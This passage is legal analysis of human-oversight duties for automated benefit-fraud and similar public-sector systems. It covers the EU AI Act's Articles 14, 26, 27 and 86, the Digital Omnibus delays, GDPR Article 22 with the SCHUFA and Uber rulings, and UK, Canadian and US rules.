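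The formula could become part of a high-risk system if it were combined with AI. In one of the European Commission's border examples, an AI system produces statistics on groups of travellers, and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named people and flags some for further checks. The two parts together are high-risk, although neither would be by itself. By the same reasoning, an agency that used a machine-learning model to choose whose income to average would probably have a high-risk system.

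Whether the Act applies thus depends on the technique a system uses. But people with false debts have the same interest in an official who can cancel them, whether the debts were calculated by a learned model or by arithmetic division.

### People outside the high-risk class

If a provider correctly uses the filter, neither it nor the agency has the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, for that system. The provider must still register the system in the database. In the recitals of the amending law, legislators call registration crucial for public accountability, but they no longer require the entry to include the provider's summary of why the system is exempt. A claimants' organisation could still look up which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but only the authorities can demand the full reasoning.

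People have less protection when a use is not on the list, because the provider has nothing to register. In recital 9, the legislators recognised that bias in, for example, tools that score applications for public permits or licences can restrict rights or effectively keep certain groups from public services. They responded by letting providers and deployers of such systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Agencies may therefore check their tools for bias, but this rule does not require them to do so or to have a person oversee the tools.

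The Act's bans on certain practices apply to every AI system, whatever its class, but even these do not cover a formula that is not AI. Administrative law's rules on hearings, reasons and appeals still apply in both cases, as does data protection law where the system processes personal data. As Robodebt showed, such remedies can take years to stop a faulty rule. An agency can also choose to follow the high-risk rules for a system outside that class, and it probably should if the system raises debts against people.

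### The new dates and the reasons for them

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates but left the list in Annex III unchanged.

| System | Date for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| New system with a use in Annex III, such as a benefit-fraud score | 2 December 2027 |
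| New product, or safety component of a product, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| System for public authorities that was already on the market or in service when the duties began to apply | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Component of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and asylum, in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Under the amended Article 111(2), the rule for existing systems covers those in place before the high-risk duties start to apply, which for Annex III is 2 December 2027. A benefits office that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts using a new model in January 2028 must comply at once. According to recital 39, the first office's supplier could also keep selling the same model to other cities after the cut-off, as long as it did not change the design. The European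 Commission's draft guidelines still give the earlier cut-off of 2 August 2026.

This gives agencies a reason to launch systems early and then avoid changing their design. An office that discovers a flaw in its model in 2028 might hesitate to rebuild it, because a significant change would make the full duties apply sooner. A small correction may not count as significant, but the office would have to be confident of that.

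In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, legislators explained that they delayed the rules because the technical standards meant to help providers comply, the guidance, and the national supervisory authorities were all late. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification and put the effective start of the rules at risk. They also insisted that the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

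That last claim is hard to accept for the period of the delay itself. A person wrongly flagged by a fraud model in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the Act would have provided under the original timetable, at least if the model was new. Public authorities also caused part of the delay they cite, and claimants bear the consequences. The Commission missed its own deadline for the guidelines, and member states were slow to set up their supervisors.

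The lack of standards is a better reason to delay some duties than others. A provider can reasonably ask how accurate a system must be, or how to document its training data, before paying for an assessment. An agency does not need a European standard to tell its officials why a claim was flagged and let them pay it anyway. However, duties that no authority supervised might have changed little in practice, and agencies that wanted to comply would have had to guess what the authorities would later accept. This supports some postponement of the technical requirements, but it does not explain why a public body already using a system should have until August 2030 to organise its own staff.

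## What the AI Act requires of providers, public bodies and overseers

Article 14, the AI Act's main article on human oversight, describes what a high-risk system must allow people to do (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as it stood on 27 July 2026). Article 16(a), quoted in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for meeting that requirement, although the overseer works for the deployer. The deployer's duties are mainly in Articles 26 and 27. A city that builds its own fraud model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

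### Oversight by design

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It does not require a person to approve every output. A system that stops payments automatically could comply with Article 14 if a supervisor can monitor it and intervene, though data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people.

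Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot make up for poor data by telling the agency to check the results. Oversight must also address risks from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. Officials can be expected to misuse a fraud score by treating it as proof of fraud, so the provider has to design against that.

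Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, for example with a screen that shows a benefits claimant's documents before the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many flagged claims one official reviews in a day, or do both. Either way, the provider makes the first decision about how the benefits office's staff should work, though it may not know how the office works. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions, so the office would be legally required to follow a caseload limit included in them.

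### The five abilities, applied to a fraud score

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a city buys a tool that scores every benefit claim from 0 to 100, holds payments on claims above 70 and sends those claims to a case handler. What would satisfy each duty in this case is open to argument, because the duties do not apply yet and no court has interpreted them.

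Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The supplier should therefore tell the city how many flags proved wrong in testing and where the tool performs badly, for example with irregular incomes. Saying that the tool is 95 per cent accurate is not enough. If 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent and the tool judges 95 per cent of both the honest and the fraudulent ones correctly, it flags 19 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones. A case handler who knows only the accuracy figure will expect nearly every flag to be right, when 72 per cent are wrong. A supervisor would also need a running count of flags to notice if they double after a change in the data.

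Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A sentence in the manual about people's trust in computers is probably not enough, because "remain" suggests awareness that lasts beyond the first day of training. The provider could show case handlers, as they work, what share of last month's flags their colleagues found to be wrong. Displaying "FRAUD" in red with "stop payment" already ticked would undermine that warning.

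Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, under point (c). A score of 80 with no explanation would not meet this requirement, and neither would a list of 40 variables with their statistical weights. A case handler could use a short statement that the claim scored high mainly because three people had claimed from the same address, and that the tool had not checked whether they share a house. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits had no such explanation. However, the provision refers to the interpretation methods "available", so a supplier whose model is hard to explain may argue that none exist. That argument should not succeed for a benefits tool, because the supplier could have chosen a simpler model.

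Point (d) covers the decision not to use the tool in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The tool meets this requirement if the case handler can release a held payment and record the reason. It does not if staff can change only the inputs while the software still determines the result, as in Australia's aged-care assessments. The supplier can only provide a way to override the output. If the city requires a manager's signature for every override but not for agreeing with a flag, few case handlers will use it, and the city is responsible for that.

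Finally, point (e) requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A machine is usually safe once it stops moving, but stopping a benefits tool can leave claimants without money if their payments stay frozen. A stop procedure that returns held claims to staff for ordinary processing, with a deadline, seems to meet the requirement. A procedure that switches off the scoring but leaves 400 payments on hold does not.

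### Two people for remote biometric identification

Only Article 14(5) requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database, but not to passport gates that only confirm that travellers are who they claim to be. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts or makes a decision based on it. Under recital 73, one of them may be the person who operates the system, and recording the two checks automatically in the system's logs can be enough.

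The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national legislators consider the requirement disproportionate. The exception has to be set out in legislation, so a police force cannot exempt itself. Legislators might accept, for example, that an officer working alone at a small border post at night has no second person to ask. But in these fields a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

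According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who identify someone in recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on that match. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

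No similar rule protects benefits claimants, so a single official may review a flagged claim. Workload probably explains part of the difference. Two people can compare a face with a photograph in a minute, but reviewing every flagged claim twice could nearly double the work.

### What the public body has to do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. In the city's benefits office, competence should include knowledge of benefits law as well as the tool, since an official who doesn't know the rules on shared housing cannot recognise when the tool has misapplied them. Authority means that the case handler may pay a flagged claim. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it presumably includes enough time, because an official with five minutes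 for a file that takes an hour cannot exercise that authority properly.

Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the tool according to the instructions and, where it controls the input data, to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the office has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the supervisory authority. It must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. A public authority must also register its use of the system in the EU database, and may not use a system that the provider has not registered.

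The office has to keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for benefits cases. In Michigan, people were still seeking compensation years after the state had accused them of fraud. Once an office deletes its logs, nobody can use them to check how long an official spent on a file. Because the period has to suit the system's purpose, a benefits office should keep its logs at least until the time for appeals has run out.

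An agency that wants to oversee a tool properly may also lack the information to do so. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks. The seller of the hiring system may not know enough about the model to document its behaviour, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. A benefits office whose supplier relies on such a model would have the same problem. Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the model's developer to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier needs. Under the Digital Omnibus, breaching this duty can now lead to a fine.

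### AI literacy after the amendment

Article 4 has applied to AI systems of every risk class since February 2025. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The amended version, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators justified the change by the burden on smaller enterprises, but the weaker duty also covers bodies such as a national benefits agency, to which that argument has little relevance.

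The amendment does not affect Article 26(2). Once the high-risk duties apply, an agency cannot answer a complaint about an untrained overseer by saying that it offered a voluntary online course. Until then, Article 4 is the agency's only general training duty under the Act, and such a course might well satisfy it.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III, it must assess how that use may affect fundamental rights. *Article 27*, an annotated copy of the provision, shows that the duty does not cover critical infrastructure systems but does apply to private bodies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these services.

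The assessment must describe the process in which the body will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also describe how the body will implement human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national supervisor for AI systems, of the results, and update the information if circumstances change.

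Done properly, this would expose some failures of oversight before the tool goes live. If the city expects 300 flags a week and a careful review takes an hour, it needs 300 hours of review a week. Four officials who can each spare 30 hours provide only 120. The city can then hire staff, raise the threshold of 70 or drop the project. If it does none of these, it cannot claim in good faith that its officials will examine every flag carefully.

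However, Article 27 does not require anyone to approve the assessment. The city must describe oversight "according to the instructions for use", so it could copy a paragraph from the supplier's manual, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment that the provider has already carried out. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) questions how well this model protects people. It counts 23 rights that the Act identifies and argues that the effects of AI reach further. The Digital Omnibus also lets deployers cross-refer to their data protection assessment, and it instructs the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to develop a questionnaire template that may include an automated tool. This saves work, but an office that can complete the form largely by cross-reference is less likely to count the hours that oversight requires.

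When a public authority registers its use of a system in the EU database, it must include a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read these entries, except those on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a closed section. A city council member could compare the benefits office's summary with its actual staffing.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental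 rights. EU or national law can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

In the city's case, the office would have to explain, for example, that the tool flagged the claim because of a shared address, that an official then asked for a tenancy agreement, and that the office stopped the benefit because none arrived. Saying only that "a computer system selected your claim" would not be enough. To give the fuller explanation, someone must know why the tool flagged the claim, so Article 86 depends on the provider having met Article 14(4)(c). The request can also expose weak oversight, since an official who only confirmed the score has little else to report.

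The right in Article 86 is less useful to a claimant whose payment is on hold, because the office may reply that it has not yet decided anything. The Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. It is therefore uncertain whether a claimant could rely on Article 86 before then.

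### Who enforces the duties, and whether public bodies can be fined

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties, and anyone who thinks a provider or deployer has broken the rules can complain to them. An equality body or another authority that protects fundamental rights can request documents about a system through the market surveillance authority. The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions that include the administration of justice. It supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If the city's fraud tool were of this kind, the AI Office would supervise the supplier while a national authority supervised the city. An investigator trying to find out whether a poor interface or an excessive workload caused a series of errors would then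 need the cooperation of both.

The maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online summary of the law. For large companies, the higher amount applies. This maximum covers breaches of Article 26 and Article 16, and through Article 16 it also covers Article 14. It does not cover Articles 4, 27 and 86, so member states set the penalties for breaching them.

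Under Article 99(8), each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. A benefits agency may therefore be fined for untrained overseers in one country but not for the same failing in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them up to €750,000 for breaches that do not involve banned practices.

A reasonable argument against fining agencies is that the money comes from taxpayers and returns to the public purse, while the agency has less to spend on the staff whose absence caused the breach. But a fine forces a public finding of fault, and ministers notice unplanned spending. A country that rules out fines still has to provide effective penalties, and the amended Article 99(1) mentions warnings and non-monetary measures. An order to stop using a fraud tool until the office has enough trained reviewers might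 help claimants more than a fine would.

### Automation bias as a legal duty

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included it, but the two scholars found little in the legislative history to explain why. A European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments in which people's confidence in AI led them to give it more autonomy than its supporting role allowed, but the final recitals omit this.

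Their main objection is that the provision requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not require anyone to prevent it. A provider may read this as a duty to notify and do no more than add a warning to the manual. The wording supports their objection. A case handler who knows that people rely too much on scores can still accept a wrong one when tired.

They also argue that the Act places the duty on the party with less control over the causes. Psychologists link automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for results and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. The bias also occurs in the deployer's office. Yet Article 14(4)(b) binds the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

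Laux and Ruschemeier rely on other parts of the Act to close these gaps. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so they reject the view that a provider meets its duty by issuing a warning, whether or not the warning works. They also read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They argue that if legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support that a deployer must provide should include awareness of it, at least as far as the deployer controls the causes. They call this reading plausible rather than certain, which seems fair.

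They also suggest, less convincingly, that automation bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to enable awareness. If awareness does not prevent the bias, an official who gives in to it may have been fully aware, so the error is not evidence of poor training. Article 14(1) is a better basis for such a case. When officials repeatedly accept wrong flags, that suggests they cannot effectively oversee the tool, whatever they know about their own weaknesses.

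Proof would be difficult on either basis, because one wrong decision rarely shows bias and re-creating an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, for example by checking the times in the logs. If the logs showed that an official cleared 60 flagged claims in an hour, the psychologist could assess those conditions without guessing what the official was thinking.

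It may also be unclear which decision would have been right. In one example from research on hiring, a tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. Its provider defines a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails that test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law may not use the provider's test. Fraud cases are easier because a payslip can often settle whether a claim was correct, though usually only if somebody has investigated the claim.

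The division of duties between provider and deployer is less uneven than Article 14(4)(b) alone suggests. Under Article 14(3)(b), the provider can identify measures for the deployer to implement, such as caseload limits, breaks and regular tests with known errors. Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to organise its resources to implement these measures, but not whether to implement them. Article 27 also requires public bodies to describe their oversight in writing. However, suppliers have a commercial reason to demand little, because requiring one reviewer for every 30 flags makes a product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

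Legislators also had a good reason to avoid a stricter duty. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the science on the causes and remedies of automation bias as uncertain, and a law that prescribed one remedy could bind agencies to it long after researchers had found it useless. A provider also cannot guarantee that no official will ever rely too much on a score. If it were liable for every such case, it might show so many warnings about possible errors that officials ignored correct flags as well, which would harm the agency and the people affected by its decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier see some of this risk even in the present wording, because it names automation bias but not the opposite error of trusting a system too little.

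The best reading of the Act is that oversight must be effective, with awareness of automation bias only a minimum. Awareness is one of five abilities the Act lists, and an official who also understands the tool's errors, can see why it flagged a claim and may override it has practical means of resisting a wrong score. On this reading, a provider that relied on a warning alone, without testing whether people catch errors when they use its interface, would fall short. This reading fits the text and gives Article 14 a purpose, but providers will answer that Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and the outcome will remain uncertain until a court rules.

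### Standards and guidelines

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference it has published in the EU's Official Journal. A standard on oversight could therefore settle in practice whether a warning in the manual is enough to comply.

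The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for these standards and have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) described the harmonised standards for high-risk systems as still in progress and at risk of delay. It also divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, while most concern organisational processes and documents. A standard on oversight could easily have the same emphasis, requiring a written warning from the provider rather than evidence that officials catch errors.

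Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence. Ideally, providers would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect the standards bodies to find this too costly for every high-risk system and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. They proposed using the standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. Legislators amended it a year later but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

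The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to comply. The original Act required them for Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, and for Article 25. The amended Article 96, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, adds Article 26, so the guidelines must now cover deployers as well. That could address part of the complaint about the uneven division, if the Commission explains what "necessary support" means for an official with a queue of flagged claims. Legislators set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on products, but none for these. They also told the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, some of which build their own models and have no supplier to explain how to oversee them.

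## When the law treats human involvement as meaningful

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, but since May 2018 Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited which decisions a public body may leave to software. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whatever technique the software uses, so it can cover an income-averaging formula like Robodebt's, which the AI Act probably would not cover.

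The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the EU, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. The court read the right as a prohibition, which binds an agency even if nobody complains. An agency may take a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

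A benefits agency will usually need a law that authorises its automated decisions, because it has no contract with the claimant, and a claimant who would lose their income by refusing can hardly consent freely. The GDPR's recitals mention monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which legislators may authorise such decisions. According to the CJEU, the law must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also oblige the agency to keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination. Article 22 allows these decisions to be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only in narrow circumstances. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

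### Why a rubber stamp does not count

An agency without such a law can stay outside Article 22 by having a person take part in each decision, but employing someone just to click "confirm" is not enough. The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines adopted in February 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

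The legal test therefore requires more than giving a human a place in the procedure. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, but an official who clicks to stop every flagged payment is also in the loop. Article 22 concerns the reason a payment was stopped, which in this case is the score, even though the official's click determined when it stopped.

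An official can also spend a long time on a case and contribute little, if everything they know about the claimant comes from the system's summary. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgement alongside a system and people who form it through the system, and note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. The regulators' phrase "all the relevant data" seems to address this problem, because an official who has read only the summary has not considered the data the system left out.

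### When producing a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

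The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because all three of the article's conditions were met. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone's ability to pay. The calculation was solely automated, because SCHUFA profiled people by computer. The score also affected the applicant significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, lenders drew "strongly" on it and banks almost always refused a loan when it was insufficient.

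It also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, since it would only have prepared the bank's decision, and the bank generally could not provide it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Splitting the work between two organisations could therefore have removed the applicant's protection.

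A critique on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, finds it less clear that a score can be a decision and notes how much the judgment depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it blindly but not when another treats it as one of ten factors. That is awkward for a credit agency, which cannot tell from its own software whether Article 22 applies. The result is still defensible, because an applicant refused on the basis of a score suffers the same harm whichever company calls itself the decision-maker.

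### A fraud score that officials nearly always follow

Suppose a national agency scores benefit claims and sends the results to cities. In one city, the score flags 300 claims and officials stop payment on 291 of them (97 per cent). If the officials simply follow the score, the situation is the same as in SCHUFA, except that public bodies replace the credit agency and the bank. The national agency would then need a law that authorises the scoring, and a law that only regulates how cities use the scores might not be enough. The Wiesbaden court had similar doubts about German law, because that law regulated the use of a credit score but not its production.

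If the city runs the tool itself, the same body produces the output and makes the decision, so the CJEU's argument about a gap in protection is weaker. This helps the city little, because its officials' decisions to stop the payments are still solely automated if the officials had no real influence on them.

The figure of 97 per cent does not prove that, however. Officials in one office might open the score and stop the payment. In another, they might ask for the tenancy agreement, telephone each claimant and find that 291 of the 300 were not entitled. Both offices agree with the tool equally often, but in the second the evidence determines the result. Its decisions should fall outside Article 22, although a claimant could argue the opposite because the CJEU emphasised how often a bad score leads to a refusal. A high rate of agreement is best treated as a reason to examine what the officials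 did. The files on the nine claims they paid would be a good place to start, because they show why officials disagreed with the tool.

Some scores only determine whom an agency investigates, as in Rotterdam, where a high score led to an interview. Whether Article 22 covers such a score depends on how much the investigation affects the person. A request for one payslip probably would not affect anyone significantly, but several months without benefits would.

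### What Uber's reviewers had to know and be able to do

The most detailed test of human review so far comes from a dispute between Uber and four drivers whose accounts it deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees had to agree to each deactivation. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. According to a summary by the law firm De Clercq, the court relied on Uber's own explanation.

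In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a news report on a trade union study. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an entry in a collection of court rulings on platform work, adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown their review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

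A public body that relies on its officials' review therefore has to prove that the review was real. A benefits office, for example, needs records of what the official saw, what they asked the claimant and why they agreed with the flag. A second signature does not help if neither person could have decided otherwise. The ruling does not require a conversation with the person in every case, but an official who has never heard the claimant's side will find it hard to show that they considered anything beyond the output.

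The same court decided two related cases that day, about what Uber and Ola, another taxi platform, had to tell their drivers. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a scholarly note on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. Metikoš expects major consequences for the much-debated right to an explanation. In 2021 the district court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right, according to the legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). The appeal court went further, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists "fraud probability scores" among the outputs that met the test for automated decisions. Those scores closely resemble the ones used to detect benefits fraud. Eurofound, an EU agency for research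 on working conditions, points out that the companies also could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision. In October 2023 Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply.

### Temporary suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. The case began with a complaint to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority considered these decisions automated because no person took part in them, and considered their effect on drivers significant because a blocked driver cannot earn. Uber will appeal, according to The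 Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

If the finding stands, it matters to any benefits office whose tool holds payments until an official reviews the claim. Even if the official reviews the claim carefully, the hold has already taken effect without human review. For a claimant with no savings, two weeks without money is probably at least as serious as two weeks without access to a taxi app. The office would need a law that authorises the hold, an official who decides on it beforehand, or a rule that payments continue during the review.

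### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also changed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would abandon Article 22's current structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also change the exception for contracts. At present, showing that a person could have made the decision equally well can help to show that automation was unnecessary. Under the proposal, this would no longer be enough. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who wrote the study behind *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, applied the change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position.

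Public bodies would gain little from the change to the contract exception, because they seldom decide on benefits or visas under a contract. A new structure that starts from permission could matter more to them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU drew on the idea of a prohibition, so agencies could argue that the new structure supports a narrower reading.

EU governments do not seem to want to restructure Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers pseudonymised data, scientific research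 and the reporting of data breaches, and mentions no change to Article 22. Talks on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. In October, the campaign group noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 of the amendments tabled by its members. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it apply.

### Two different questions

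Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person really took part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can effectively oversee the system.

An agency can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a tool flags certain housing benefit claims without giving a reason. An experienced official treats the flag only as a prompt, reads all the documents, speaks to the claimant and decides on the evidence. A person clearly took part in that decision. But the supplier has provided no error rates, no explanation of the flags and no means of monitoring them, so nobody at the office can see that since an update in May the tool has flagged almost everyone with a foreign bank account. The official clears these claimants, but only after each has gone through an investigation that the flag should not have triggered.

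A system may also satisfy Article 14 yet make decisions without meaningful human involvement under Article 22. Suppose another office lets its system process 2,000 benefit renewals a night and refuse those that fail its checks. A trained supervisor can see the reasons for every refusal, compare the figures with earlier nights, reverse any result and stop the whole run. On a normal night she examines 50 cases. This arrangement could satisfy Article 14, but nobody takes part in the decision when the system refuses a renewal she never opened. Her power to reverse the refusal is not enough, because Article 22 requires actual influence on the decision. The refusal is lawful only if one of the exceptions applies, which for a benefits office means a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards.

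The consequences of failing the tests also differ. Article 22 sets a threshold: once a person's involvement is meaningful, its safeguards no longer apply, however heavily that person relied on the score. Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, writing from law and psychology, have criticised this sharp division between automated and human decisions, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws on their argument to warn that an official may be formally responsible while relying too much on the machine. Article 14 has no such threshold and also covers decision support, but it mainly binds the provider. A claimant can take a breach of the GDPR to court and seek compensation. Under the AI Act, they can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation, which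 helps them less if the harm has already happened.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

Three other governments have written rules on human involvement in automated decisions. The rules differ most in whether a person must act before the decision or only afterwards.

| Rules | When a person has to act | What the rules ask of that person |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | After the decision if the individual asks for it, unless a person was already meaningfully involved | Involvement that is "meaningful", judged partly by how far the decision rests on profiling |
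| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in June 2025 | Before the decision, for systems at the two higher of four impact levels | To make the final decision, with training on the system |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 | While the agency uses a high-impact system, and afterwards on appeal where appropriate | To interpret and act on the output and manage its risks, with sufficient training |

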